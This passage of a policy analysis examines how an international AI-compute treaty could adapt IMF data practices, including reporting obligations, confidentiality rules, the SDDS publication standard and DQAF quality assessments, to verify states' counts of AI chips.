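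The IMF does not excuse a government from reporting because of a national law, even one on national security, or a contract that forbids disclosure. Governments therefore need the power to collect the data they have promised to report. The U.S. Code's *Obtaining and furnishing information to the Fund* allows the President to require any person to supply information essential for answering an IMF request, and penalizes refusal. A state that joined a compute treaty would need a similar law covering data-centre operators, including foreign ones. Without it, the ministry in the opening example could leave out the foreign cloud company's 80,000 chips and claim that it had no power to ask about them.

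A state that hosts frontier data centres would struggle to claim that it cannot report the chips inside them. An operator knows how many it has because it bought them, insures them and bills customers for their time. A small, poor country with one huge foreign-run site needs a return from only one company. Incapacity is a more plausible defence for chips in small scattered groups, smuggled chips, and chips that residents rent abroad. The IMF's Article VIII, Section 5 explicitly allows for such difficulty in reporting cross-border investments, which members must report only "so far as it is possible". Those words add little, because the IMF applies the capacity defence to all data. A compute treaty could allow the defence only for these harder cases.

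Giving states the benefit of the doubt is a bigger problem. When the IMF excuses a gap in a country's statistics, the main result is poorer analysis. Under a treaty, an excused gap may keep the total below the threshold, so a government could gain by underfunding its own counting office. The treaty should therefore separate blame from classification. An honest state that cannot count its compute would face no penalty, but the certifier would treat the uncounted capacity as present, up to a ceiling based on electricity supply, until somebody counted it. This would reverse the IMF's presumption, but only for deciding whether the threshold has been reached. It would have little effect on a poor country with few large grid connections, because its ceiling would be low.

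### Totals that reveal one company's business

The exemption for corporate affairs rarely lets a state withhold an economic statistic like GDP, which adds up the output of thousands of firms. It is more likely to apply to figures on AI chips, because in most states a few companies own most of the chips.

Suppose a state has two large operators. North owns 550,000 H100-equivalents, South owns 350,000, and the state publishes a total of 900,000. South can subtract its own share to learn exactly how much compute North has, and North can do the same to South. If the total rises by 100,000 in the next quarter and South has bought nothing, South also knows how fast North is expanding.

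Adding small operators to the total does little to hide North's figure from South. If they own 20,000 chips together, the total is 920,000, and South can subtract its own 350,000 to get 570,000, which is less than 4% above North's true figure. Many statistical offices withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely, say to within 10%. Under such a rule, this state's office would not publish the state's compute stock.

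The IMF's practice suggests that the exemption could also keep the figure from the certifier. In its 2024 review, the IMF asked for aggregate figures on each type of financial institution but added that a member need not report a category with only one corporation. Members can file in confidence, so the exemption evidently applies even to confidential reports. Under such a rule, a state with a single AI operator could withhold its entire national total, and a government could qualify by merging its data-centre companies into one.

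With two operators the answer is less clear. The certifier cannot work out what either company owns from the total alone, so the state would probably have to file the total, though it could reasonably object to publication. But if North publishes its holdings in its annual report, the certifier can also subtract them from the total to find the other company's. The register of clusters that Scher and colleagues propose would almost certainly be exempt, since it lists chips site by site.

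American law is stricter than the IMF's Articles, which let a member withhold details that would disclose a company's affairs, though many members provide them voluntarily. The U.S. Code forbids the government to pass on information it has compelled if the detail would disclose any person's affairs. If Congress put the same rule in a law on compute, the United States could not file a register of its companies' data centres unless the companies volunteered the information.

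A compute treaty therefore cannot borrow the exemption as it stands. It could require company-level data from every state while protecting those data from publication. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way. States must declare individual plants that private companies run, and an annex protects confidential information. The IMF's lending offers another approach. When a country wants to borrow, the IMF may ask for data on individual firms. Refusing is not a breach, but the country may not get the loan. A treaty could likewise make access to imported chips depend on a full register, though this would put little pressure on a state that makes its own chips.

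### Filing in confidence

The IMF has extensive rules for secret data. A member can restrict a figure to staff with a strict need to know, and the IMF may not publish it without the member's consent. Staff who leak data can lose their jobs. The Executive Board can receive the most sensitive figures orally, on paper in a secure office, or in encrypted documents that directors cannot copy. The staff also planned to launch a new platform for confidential submissions by early 2026.

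The staff may not keep required data from the Board, however. Any director can ask for the data, although such requests are very rare. Officials authorised by member governments can also read confidential documents on the Board's secure system. Central banks can probably accept this, but a state filing its chip register would be giving a rival government's representative the right to ask for it. A compute treaty would need a narrower rule that let only a few named staff see the register and gave the governing body only the total, or only whether the total exceeded the threshold.

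*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more optimistic about this kind of data. It considers declarations of who owns AI chips less sensitive than declarations of what the chips are doing, and suggests that technology for proving compliance without revealing secrets could protect ownership declarations. In principle, North and South could each enter an encrypted count into a shared calculation that reveals only whether the total exceeds one million. The certifier would still have to check that both counts were accurate.

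Even good confidentiality rules may not satisfy governments. In a survey for the 2024 review, most countries that did not give the IMF data on currency interventions cited confidentiality as the main reason. IMF staff first proposed compulsory quarterly figures with a three-month delay, but after objections they settled for half-yearly figures with a six-month delay. They acknowledged that this would significantly limit their analysis. The same compromise would be much worse for compute. If a state growing at China's rate truthfully declared 650,000 chips, it would have about a million by the day the figure arrived and 1.6 million by the time the next figure replaced it.

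### Military compute

The most obvious objection to such a duty is that states will not disclose military compute. The IMF's rule on national security law may not answer this objection, because the IMF mostly asks for broad economic totals in which defence is one item among many. A count of military AI chips would reveal much more about a country's armed forces, and governments would probably refuse to join a treaty that required it without any protection.

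Physical checks are also harder at military sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections and other ways of tracking compute may leak sensitive information when an AI data centre is part of a military installation. It lists keeping AI data centres separate from military installations as a possible measure. That would help with commercial data centres on military bases, but not with chips the armed forces use for secret work.

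There are at least three ways to accommodate such a state. Suppose it has 900,000 civilian and 150,000 military H100-equivalents, and the threshold is one million.

| Reply to the objection | What the state files | What the certifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 900,000 civilian; between 50,000 and 200,000 military | The total lies between 950,000 and 1.1 million, so it may or may not exceed the threshold |
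| Confidential filing | 900,000 civilian and 150,000 military, for a few named staff only | The total exceeds the threshold, if the military figure is true |
| Declared exclusion | 900,000 civilian, and a statement that military chips are left out | Civilian compute is below the threshold; the national total is unknown |

A range works well when all of it falls on one side of the threshold. Otherwise the treaty could use the upper end, which would give the state a reason to narrow the range.

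Confidential filing gives the certifier the best figure, but the other parties have to trust the certifier. They might also work out the secret military count. If the certifier published a total of 1,050,000 and the civilian companies' holdings were known, anyone could subtract those holdings from the total, as South did with North. To prevent this, the certifier would have to publish only its finding that the state was above the threshold. It would also have to persuade the state to let somebody verify the military count, because secrecy alone does not secure that access.

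A declared exclusion is probably the easiest option to negotiate and the most damaging to the certifier's work. In the example, the state avoids the heavier duties even though its true total is above the threshold. The certifier also loses a way to detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats checking for anything undeclared as a separate task from checking the declarations. An unlisted data centre would normally be evidence of a breach, but with an open-ended exclusion the state could reply that the site was military. To prevent this, the treaty could require the state to file a confidential list of excluded sites in advance, and cap their total electrical power draw.

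## Publishing figures to a common standard and calendar

Only a few officials see a confidential filing. If the state also publishes its figure, rival governments, researchers and companies can check it for mistakes, and anyone can see when it is late. The SDDS, the IMF's voluntary publication standard, relies on this kind of public scrutiny.

The IMF created its Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) in response to the Mexican financial crisis of 1994–95. Mexico had been spending its foreign reserves to support the peso but published their level only a few times a year, so investors learned late how little was left. According to the IMF's *Tenth Review of the International Monetary Fund's Data Standards Initiatives* (2022), a committee of the IMF's governors called for a common standard in October 1995, and the Executive Board approved the SDDS in March 1996.

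Later crises exposed further gaps in the IMF's standard. After the Asian crisis of 1997–98, the IMF added figures on foreign-currency liquidity and external debt. After the crisis of 2008, it required countries to report their foreign assets and liabilities every quarter instead of every year. The drafters of a compute standard would have to guess which figures will matter in a crisis before one happens.

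### What subscribers commit to

Subscribers must meet all the requirements, which cover the data themselves, public access, the integrity of the statistical process, and the information users need to judge quality.

For each category of data, the SDDS prescribes coverage, frequency ("periodicity") and the longest permitted delay ("timeliness"). Countries must publish their total official reserves monthly, within a week of the month's end. *Behind Schedule?* (Quast 2025), an IMF working paper, lists the other deadlines, including 30 days for consumer prices, 60 for merchandise trade and 90 for GDP. A central bank can get its reserves figure from its own books, while GDP depends on surveys of thousands of firms. Compute stock falls somewhere in between, since a few operators hold most of the chips but the ministry still has to ask them for the figures.

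Two tools support public access. The advance release calendar gives the publication date of each figure for the current month and at least the next three, which makes it hard for a government to delay an awkward number without anyone noticing. The national summary data page puts all the required data on one official web page.

The integrity rules mostly require disclosure. A subscriber must state which officials see a figure before its release and whether ministers comment on it on release, but the SDDS does not forbid either practice. The subscriber must also announce major changes of method in advance. The quality rules require it to publish its methods and enough detail for users to cross-check the totals. Since the 2008 crisis, it must also state in its metadata where its methods depart from international ones.

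The SDDS lets subscribers use "flexibility options" to publish a limited number of data categories less often or later than prescribed. The extra time is usually no longer than one reporting period, so a monthly figure may arrive about a month late. Government finances are among the categories for which countries use these options most. Some items, such as indicators of the health of banks, are encouraged but not required. The 2022 review added encouraged items on subjects including public debt and climate policy, but it added no new requirements because the pandemic had strained statistical offices.

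The SDDS is the middle of three tiers, and countries choose one according to their statistical capacity.

| Tier | Intended for | Data categories | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced General Data Dissemination System (e-GDDS), since 2015 | Countries at an early stage of statistical development | 15 encouraged | 112 at the end of 2022, of which 73 published data |
| SDDS, since 1996 | Countries that borrow, or want to borrow, on international markets | 19 required | 47 at the end of 2023 |
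| SDDS Plus, since 2012 | Countries whose financial sectors matter to the whole system | 28 required | 32 in March 2026 |

The e-GDDS figures come from the IMF (2023), and the SDDS count comes from Quast's list of members. allAfrica's *Maurice devient le premier pays africain à adopter le SDDS Plus* reports that Mauritius became the 32nd member of the SDDS Plus, the top tier. New members have five years to fully meet its additional requirements. The United States has belonged to the SDDS Plus since 2015, and China joined the SDDS the same year. The two governments that a compute treaty would need most therefore already publish economic data to an international calendar.

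### What the IMF monitors

IMF staff monitor every SDDS and SDDS Plus member monthly and publish an observance report on each one once a year. The report covers five points:

- whether the country published all the required data;
- whether it met the standard's deadlines;
- whether it kept to the dates in its own calendar;
- whether the data appeared on the national summary data page;
- whether it certified its metadata.

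A check mark in the report means a figure was on time, a negative number shows the delay in days, and an X means the figure never appeared on the page. The IMF has procedures for countries that fail to comply, and since 2022 it can suspend those procedures if the cause is beyond the government's control, such as a pandemic or natural disaster.

None of the five points concerns whether the figures are true, so an invented figure can earn a perfect report. Even the metadata certificate comes from the country itself, which confirms once a year that its description of its methods is accurate. (The IMF built the DQAF partly to fill this gap.)

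Argentina shows that this limit matters in practice. Its government replaced senior staff at the statistical office in 2007, according to MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013), and the IMF censured the country in 2013 over its inflation and growth data. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016 (IMF, 2016). Argentina seems to have remained an SDDS subscriber throughout, since Quast's list for the end of 2023 includes it, with November 1999 as the date it met the requirements, and mentions no readmission. The IMF's website describes SDDS subscription as a sign of "good statistical citizenship", which a reader could easily take as a judgement on the figures.

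Mauritius, which has subscribed to the SDDS since 2012, may be another example. Its prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, told parliament in March 2026 that official statistics had been "embellished" under political pressure before November 2024. Ramgoolam was accusing his predecessors, so his claim needs independent support. He also said that the SDDS Plus would make manipulation much harder. It might help a little, because outsiders could compare each additional series with the rest, but the IMF would still not monitor for manipulation.

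### Measuring how punctual countries are

Quast converted the observance reports for 78 economies from 2006 to 2023 into a monthly index. Each figure gets a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (permitted delay − days late) / permitted delay

A figure that is three days late scores 90 if the permitted delay is 30 days, as for consumer prices, but 57 if the permitted delay is seven days, as for reserves. The score is zero if the extra delay is as long as the permitted one. Publishing early does not raise the score, because rushing can make a figure less accurate. The global index is the simple average across countries and categories.

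It has stayed between 92 and 99 throughout, so subscribers mostly keep their promises. But its trend fell from about 96 or 97 to 94 or 95, mainly after 2017. The worst performers have a large influence on the average, so the drop probably reflects long delays in a few countries more than a general slip. If every country had slipped equally, two points would mean a delay of less than a day for consumer prices. Quast checked that the drop does not simply result from new countries joining.

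Data on government finances are the least punctual, especially where regional governments raise much of the tax and the central government has to collect their figures. A federal state that relied on its provinces to count data centres might have the same trouble. Emerging economies have also been less punctual than advanced ones since 2017, though the gap narrowed in 2023. Quast suggests that tight budgets are a cause. Foreign aid for statistics in emerging economies fell between 2013 and 2017, and cuts in spending on general public services, which is only a rough proxy for what statistical offices receive, tended to precede delays in fiscal data by about three years.

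Delays also have some predictive value. When fiscal data became less punctual, central government debt tended to grow faster afterwards. Quast also tested whether a model using changes in punctuality over the previous four years could identify quarters with a recession. Given a random quarter with a recession and a random one without, the model assigns the recession quarter a higher risk about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For banking, currency and debt crises, the figure is 69%. These are correlations, and punctuality adds little to the recession forecast once the model includes past economic growth.

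The timing of a delay in publishing compute figures could be similarly informative. If a state publishes on time for three years, then misses two dates just as its total approaches the threshold, the certifier has good reason to ask questions. Nobody could notice this pattern unless the calendar had been fixed in advance.

### Does subscribing lower borrowing costs?

Stanley Fischer, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, argued in 2002 that nothing would do more to raise standards than cheaper borrowing for the countries that met them. Researchers have tested whether subscribers borrow more cheaply by looking at the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

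Cady (2005), in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?*, studied new bonds that several emerging economies had issued in dollars, yen and euros. After a country subscribed to the SDDS, its spreads were on average almost 20%, or about 55 basis points, lower, which saves $5.5 million a year on a $1 billion bond. The estimate is not very stable, since Cady (2004), a paper with the same title, put the reduction at about 75 basis points.

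Such comparisons are difficult because countries choose when to subscribe. A government that is bringing down inflation and repairing its budget may join the SDDS in the same year, and investors would then charge it less to borrow even if they knew nothing about the standard.

Choi and Hashimoto's *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms on Emerging Market Sovereign Bond* (2017) addressed this with an event study, which tracks spreads around the date of joining. It found that spreads were 15% lower a year after a country joined the SDDS or the first tier's predecessor, and that the decision to join was largely unrelated to the state of the economy. The IMF's research summary, *Transparency Pays* (2017), adds that the result holds after allowing for crises, IMF loans, the adoption of inflation targets and the level of external debt. These checks make the result more credible, but they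 cannot fully rule out that investors were responding to a government's general intention to reform, which no dataset records.

Later studies differ on which countries benefit most. Gonzalez-Garcia (2022), in *Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency*, also found that spreads fall after countries join, with the largest gains in countries with weaker governance. *Assessing the Returns on Investment in Data Openness and Transparency* instead found larger gains from transparency in countries with stronger institutions. It estimated that greater transparency could have saved countries in Sub-Saharan Africa up to 14.5 basis points. This is much less than Cady's figure, but the paper measured transparency in general, not the effect of joining a standard.

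Together, the studies make it plausible that investors modestly reward emerging economies for joining the standard. Most are IMF publications, and the IMF has an interest in its own standard succeeding. The studies also measure the effect of joining, so they do not show that investors reward accurate figures over false ones published on time.

### A draft standard for compute

Most of the SDDS would work for compute with little change. The draft below assumes a treaty threshold of one million H100-equivalents, counted by location.

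| Item | Status | Frequency | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock on the territory, in bands | Prescribed | Monthly | 14 days |
| Chips that residents own or rent abroad, and chips that foreigners rent in the country | Prescribed | Quarterly | 60 days |
| AI chips imported, exported, produced and retired | Prescribed | Quarterly | 60 days |
| Number of training runs above the treaty's limit for notification | Prescribed | Quarterly | 30 days |
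| Training compute of each such run, with a margin of error | Encouraged | Quarterly | 90 days |
| Electricity use of large data centres | Encouraged | Quarterly | 90 days |

The stock figure has to be monthly because the stock can grow so fast. Suppose a state truthfully reports 800,000 H100-equivalents and is growing at China's recent rate of 146% a year. With quarterly figures and a 30-day delay, it would have crossed the threshold and reached about 1.08 million by the time the next figure appeared. With monthly figures and a 14-day delay, it would have reached about 890,000. Collecting monthly returns seems feasible because large operators keep inventories anyway. States far below the threshold could report quarterly, much as countries with less statistical capacity use the e-GDDS.

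Publishing in bands protects companies such as North, whose holdings South could work out from an exact total. If the state publishes only that the total lies between 750,000 and one million, South, with its own 350,000 chips, can conclude only that North has between 400,000 and 650,000. The state would send the exact total to the certifier on the same day. The threshold should be the edge of a band, so that the published band shows which side of the threshold the state claims to be on. The disadvantage is that outsiders can no longer spot small errors.

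The third item provides a cross-check. The stock at the end of a quarter should equal the stock at the start, plus imports and production, minus exports and retired chips. If a state starts with 500,000 chips, imports 80,000, exports 10,000 and retires 5,000, it should end with 565,000. If it reports 520,000, it has to explain the missing 45,000. Exporting countries also publish trade data, so comparing the two sets of figures could reveal understated imports. The certifier would need the exact underlying figures to carry out this check, and it would not catch smuggled chips.

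The metadata should give the chip types covered, the conversion factor for each, the numerical precision, the smallest cluster included and any military exclusion. They should also give the share of operators that replied and explain how the ministry estimated the rest. A total with a 70% response rate includes estimates for far more operators than the same total with a 99% rate.

The IMF's practice of using a fixed reference date needs changing, because a state could make its figure look smaller for that day, as banks sometimes do with their balance sheets at the end of a quarter. Ending a lease and signing it again would be an easy way to do this, though moving chips abroad overnight is hard. The certifier could instead choose the reference date at random after the month ends, since operators' records should show what they had on any date. The publication date would stay fixed. Flexibility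 options should apply only to the second item, because an extra month's delay for the main figure would undo the benefit of monthly reporting.

### What could reward states for joining

Bond investors have little reason to care how many AI chips a government counts. Banks that lend to data centres might want the figures, because a glut of chips would lower rents and make their loans riskier. But any savings would go to companies, and lenders would not care whether a country was above or below a treaty threshold.

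Some countries join a standard without any financial reward. The IMF left SDDS Plus members out of its analysis of borrowing costs because it expected their spreads to respond less, yet 31 economies had joined by the end of 2023. Prestige and pressure from other governments may be enough to persuade a country that already has most of the data and loses nothing by publishing them, but a state close to a compute threshold has more to lose.

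Access to chips would be a stronger reward for states that import them. Exporting countries could grant export licences faster to states with a complete publication record. This would give the exporting governments, above all the United States, a power over the standard that no single government has over the bond market.

Presuming that uncounted capacity is present could also encourage states to publish. Suppose outside estimates put a state's stock between 700,000 and 1.2 million, and the certifier assumes the upper end for any state that does not publish. A state with 800,000 would then have a strong reason to publish, because it would otherwise face the heavier duties. A state with 1.1 million would gain nothing by staying silent, because the certifier already assumes that it is above the threshold. Economists who study disclosure call this unravelling. Once silence counts against people,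 those with good news disclose it, and others can infer that the rest probably have bad news.

The argument assumes that states cannot publish false figures without being caught. If the state with 1.1 million can publish 800,000 undetected, the reward for publishing also rewards false figures. Bond investors can compare an official inflation rate with prices in shops, but few outsiders can count the chips inside a data centre. The reward should therefore depend on both publication and the certifier's assessment of how the state produced its figure.

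## Assessing how the figures are produced

An assessor cannot tell from a total of 840,000 chips whether a ministry counted them or guessed. To find out, the assessor has to examine whether operators must answer the statistical office's questions, how its staff handle missing answers, and whether a minister can interfere. The IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework* (DQAF) sets out what to examine, in terms general enough for most official statistics.

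### From dimensions to indicators

The framework numbers its prerequisites 0 and its five dimensions of quality 1 to 5:

- 0, prerequisites: the law, staff, money and management behind the statistics;
- 1, integrity: whether officials work impartially, openly and by ethical rules;
- 2, methodological soundness: whether definitions, scope and classifications follow international standards;
- 3, accuracy and reliability: whether the source data and techniques are sound, and whether officials check their results;
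- 4, serviceability: whether the figures are frequent, prompt and consistent, with orderly revisions;
- 5, accessibility: whether users can get the data, the metadata and help.

These six parts contain 22 elements, which break down into 50 indicators. Element 0.1, for example, is the legal and institutional environment, and it has four indicators:

- 0.1.1: it is clear who has to collect, process and publish the statistics;
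- 0.1.2: the agencies that produce data share them and coordinate their work adequately;
- 0.1.3: officials keep each respondent's data confidential and use them only for statistics;
- 0.1.4: officials secure replies through a "legal mandate and/or measures to encourage response".

Because of the "and/or" in 0.1.4, an office without legal powers can pass if it persuades people to reply. That is reasonable for a survey of thousands of households, where a few refusals rarely change the result much, but too lenient for a survey of data-centre operators, where a single operator may own a third of the country's chips.

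The indicators are broken down into more detailed points, which differ from one dataset to another. The IMF has written these points for six datasets, including the national accounts and consumer prices, but someone would have to write them for compute.

Assessors grade each item as practice observed, largely observed, largely not observed, or not observed, or mark it as not applicable. In published reports, "largely observed" means that departures from good practice are too small to cast doubt on the authorities' ability to follow it, while "largely not observed" means that the authorities need to take significant action. The A to D grades for data adequacy are a separate instrument. The IMF's *Fourth Review of the Fund's Data Standards' Initiatives* (2001) contains a sample assessment of an invented Country A, which gets less than the top grade for element 0.1 because nobody faces a penalty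 for ignoring its surveys.

The IMF warned that the framework is not an audit and that assessors must not apply it mechanically. They should ask whether the country achieves the purpose of a missing practice in some other way, and whether procedures that exist on paper actually work. The results also depend on how much officials are willing to reveal, which is a serious limitation if a government has something to hide.

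### The reports and their findings

The IMF publishes these assessments in its Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs). The reports cover twelve areas, including banking supervision and insolvency law, and their data modules deal with statistics. The IMF prepares and publishes a report only at the member country's request.

The earliest data modules, from 1999, mainly compared publication practices with the IMF's standards. Modules since early 2001 have used the DQAF. According to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Experience with the Data Module ROSCs* (2003), a mission typically lasts two weeks. Its specialists question officials, consult users such as investment banks and rating agencies, and discuss a draft report with the authorities before leaving. The authorities can publish a response alongside the report.

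The first 15 DQAF assessments covered countries as different as Sweden, Turkey, Chile and Senegal. On average, the reports came out almost seven months after the mission ended, and Costa Rica's took more than a year. Such a delay matters less for an assessment of methods than for the figure itself, because an office may use the same questionnaire for years.

Countries with strong statistical laws and institutions generally had better data, and SDDS subscribers scored higher than other countries on most aspects of quality. But most countries had trouble getting adequate source data, and only a few routinely studied their own revisions. Some countries also had problems with integrity. One statistical office could not collect data until a minister had prescribed the contents and the national assembly had approved them. In another country, outside influence seemed to be delaying an update of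 the weights in the consumer price index.

The link between good laws and good data is plausible, though these 15 reports are weak evidence for it. The countries had volunteered, and the same assessors graded both the laws and the data. Rich countries also tend to have better laws and better data.

The contrast between monetary and government finance statistics is more useful for compute. Monetary statistics were the strongest almost everywhere, because banks supply good data directly to the central bank and the statistics are simple to compile. Government finance statistics were the weakest, often because they left out bodies beyond the central government. A compute inventory could resemble the monetary statistics, since large operators know what they own. But central banks usually have legal power over the banks that report to them, and few ministries have comparable power over data centres.

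A visit by specialists also gets better answers than a form. The economist Morten Jerven gives an example in *Data and Statistics at the IMF* (2016), a paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. When a UN commission asked African countries whether they followed the 1993 or a later edition of the System of National Accounts, all but two said yes. In the same year, the African Development Bank asked them about five specific features that countries often fail to adopt, and only two could confirm that they applied them. An assessor of compute figures should likewise ask which speed the ministry assigns to each chip, not whether it follows the manual.

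The IMF now makes little use of these reports. Jerven counted 111 data modules since 1999, with twelve to sixteen a year from 2003 to 2006. The annual number fell after the IMF cut its staff in 2007–08. At the pace of 2013–14, the IMF would have needed more than a century to assess every member, and by early 2016 it had suspended the programme, at least temporarily. IMF staff guidance from December 2025 still names the DQAF as the framework for such reports, but there is little sign that regular assessments have resumed.

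A compute treaty would need fewer visits than the IMF's assessments did. If 20 states hosted nearly all the large clusters, a body that ran sixteen missions a year, as the IMF did at its peak, could return to each state about every fifteen months. Each mission would also examine one dataset instead of six. But the treaty would have to make the visits compulsory, since a state hiding chips would not invite assessors.

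### A worked assessment of a compute inventory

A hypothetical state's digital ministry counts AI chips twice a year. It sends a questionnaire to the 60 data-centre operators on the electricity regulator's list, but no law obliges them to answer. The 42 that reply report a total of 640,000 H100-equivalents. For the other 18, the ministry knows only that their sites can draw 560 megawatts in total. It assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, and that half of the power is used for AI. This gives 200,000 chips, so the ministry publishes a total of 840,000, well below a treaty threshold of one million.

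| Part of the DQAF | What the assessor asks | Evidence that counts | Plausible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Who is responsible for the count, and can they make operators answer? | A cabinet order names the ministry, but it has three staff for the task, and the 18 silent operators face no penalty | Largely not observed |
| Integrity | Could anyone change the figure for political reasons, and would outsiders know? | The survey rules are public, but the minister sees the total two days early and the ministry does not disclose this | Largely observed |
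| Methodological soundness | Do the definitions, coverage and units follow an international standard? | The ministry has written definitions, but governments have agreed on no manual to compare them with | Not applicable until the treaty has a manual |
| Accuracy and reliability | Are the returns complete and correct, and is the estimate for missing operators sound? | Staff do not compare returns with customs records or invoices, and nobody has tested the 50% assumption | Largely not observed |
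| Serviceability | Do the figures come often and promptly enough, and do they fit together over time? | The ministry publishes two totals a year, each four months late, and changes old totals without notice | Not observed |
| Accessibility | Can users find the figures and understand them? | The total and the methods appear online on a date announced in advance, with a contact address | Observed |

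The last column simplifies the IMF's practice. As Jerven notes, the IMF does not combine its ratings into one grade per dimension. It also compares a country's scores with those of similar countries, so the benchmark depends on how well those countries score. A compute treaty should use a fixed benchmark, so that a state cannot pass merely because similar states count badly.

The most important weakness for the treaty is the estimate for the 18 silent operators. If 60% of their power serves AI and their chips are newer models that do 1.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as an H100, they have 384,000 H100-equivalents and the national total is 1,024,000, which is above the threshold. With the same chips, the total would range from 640,000 if none of their power served AI to 1.28 million if all of it did.

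A grade of "largely not observed" does not convey this range, so the certifier would have to calculate it separately. It could then conclude that the inventory is good enough to show the state has fewer than two million chips, but not fewer than one million. The certifier could also tell the ministry which operators to pursue. If three of the 18 account for most of the 560 megawatts, their returns would remove most of the uncertainty.

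Giving the ministry legal power to compel answers would help most, but it would conflict with indicator 0.1.3, under which officials use returns only for statistics. Statisticians promise this so that firms have no reason to lie. Compute returns would not be purely statistical, because they could trigger treaty duties for the state and, through it, for the operators. Letting a certifier check individual returns would depart even further from the promise. Compute returns should therefore work more like the returns banks send to their supervisors, with confidentiality for the company and penalties for false answers.

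The ministry may also need practical help. After the IMF's early assessments, many governments asked for technical assistance, and Namibia alone had received eight missions by the end of 2002. A treaty body could lend specialists in the same way, though different staff should carry out the next assessment.

### Good offices with false numbers, and weak offices with true ones

Jerven describes a data module report as an evaluation of the inputs that a good statistical system presumably needs. The report does not establish whether the figures are right, so readers have to judge for themselves whether inflation is understated or growth is biased.

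Suppose the ministry gets its legal powers, hires more staff and counts 1,040,000 chips correctly, but an official in the prime minister's office changes the total to 940,000 before the state files it. The questionnaires, the calculations and the staff's conduct would all pass an assessment. The assessors might notice the change by comparing the filed total with the working files, but only if somebody showed them the real files.

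A certifier could make this harder by adding a step to the IMF's method. Operators would send copies of their returns to the certifier on the day they sent them to the ministry, and the certifier would recalculate the total. Anyone who wanted to change the total would then have to change the returns too, which would require the operators' help. This would not catch an operator that lies in its own return, so the treaty would still need inspections.

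An office can also report honestly and still fail most of the assessment. A small country might have one large data centre, run by a foreign company. Each year an official phones the manager, learns that the site has 50,000 chips, and writes the number down. The country has no statistical law for compute, no release calendar and no revision policy, so it would get poor grades. Yet its figure may be correct, and even if the error were large, the country's true total would be far below one million. Assessing such a country in full would waste the certifier's time, and a single visit to the site would give better evidence.

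Weak methods can also produce large errors without any dishonesty. In 2010 Ghana raised its GDP estimate by more than 60% after updating its methods, and in 2014 Nigeria raised its own by 89%. Jerven reports that such revisions have moved some countries from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group. A comparable revision to a compute inventory could suddenly change a state's obligations.

The Nigerian case also shows how easily people take praise for a method as approval of a number. The IMF's Statistics Department had helped with the revision but considered it unfinished, advised Nigeria to delay publication, and stressed that the IMF had no authority to endorse GDP figures. At the announcement, the head of the IMF's mission said that the IMF wholeheartedly endorsed Nigeria's efforts to improve its statistics. People online turned this into a claim that the IMF had endorsed the numbers.

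A certifier of compute figures would face the same problem, so it should issue separate statements on the method and on the number. Some statistical offices already go further than the DQAF. The framework of Uganda's national statistics bureau (UBOS 2026) covers statistical outputs as well as institutions and processes, and it leads to certification. But a national bureau that certifies its own country's statistics would not be independent enough for a treaty.

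### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

A government can put pressure on statisticians without changing their figures. On 1 August 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment data. The bureau estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000.

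Trump claimed the figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad. He also accused the bureau of overstating job growth before the 2024 election, citing an earlier downward revision of 818,000 jobs. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the bureau had not adequately explained its large revisions, and that the president wanted his own people there to make the numbers more transparent and reliable.

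The administration had some reason to worry about the quality of the figures. The response rate in the survey of employers had fallen from about 60% before the pandemic to about 43%. In September 2025 the bureau's preliminary annual check against tax records lowered its estimate of that March's employment by 911,000. The White House presented this as proof that the bureau had needed new leadership.

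William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and explained that the commissioner does not produce the estimates and sees them only when they are final. The bureau routinely revises its monthly figures as late replies come in. It had also announced a downward revision of 818,000 jobs in August 2024, before the election, which was unlikely to help the Democrats. The administration produced no evidence that anyone had falsified a figure.

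On this evidence, the critics have the stronger case. Falling response rates and large revisions belong under accuracy and reliability. They are reasons to improve a survey, but they do not show bias. The DQAF treats published revisions as good practice because they let users see how far off early estimates tend to be.

The commissioner's dismissal is harder to grade under integrity. None of the eight integrity indicators in the general framework mentions how a government appoints or removes the head of a statistical office. US law gives the commissioner a four-year term but lets the president end it early. The White House sees the employment figures before their release, but the rules for this access are published, as the DQAF requires. An assessor who checked only the indicators might therefore have given the bureau the same grades on 31 July, before the dismissal, and on 2 August, after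 it.

The most relevant indicator is 1.1.1, which requires officials to produce statistics impartially. The bureau's next monthly report, in September, was also unwelcome to the White House, showing only 22,000 new jobs in August and revising June's small gain to a loss of 13,000. This suggests that the staff had not started to soften the figures. But one report cannot show how they would behave under years of pressure, and future commissioners now know that bad news can get them fired. "Largely observed" seems a fairer grade for this indicator than "observed".

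Suppose the head of a national compute inventory receives late returns and raises the total from 960,000 to 1,040,000, and the government dismisses her the same day. Her successor has a strong reason to be cautious about the next late return. A treaty could hardly forbid such dismissals, since governments must be able to replace incompetent managers, but it could require the government to publish its reasons and notify the certifier at once. The certifier would then recalculate the latest totals from the operators' returns and interview the former head, without waiting for the next scheduled assessment.

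## Reviewing the figures in a yearly consultation

Specialists in statistical methods rarely visit a country, but IMF economists come to most members about once a year for the Article IV consultation. They use the country's figures to judge its budget, interest rates and banks. Because they have to fit imports, output and tax revenue into one forecast, they often notice when the numbers are inconsistent. A treaty could set up a similar yearly review of each state's compute. Its value would depend on what the reviewers are allowed to see and how candidly they grade the figures.

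### From the staff visit to the press notice

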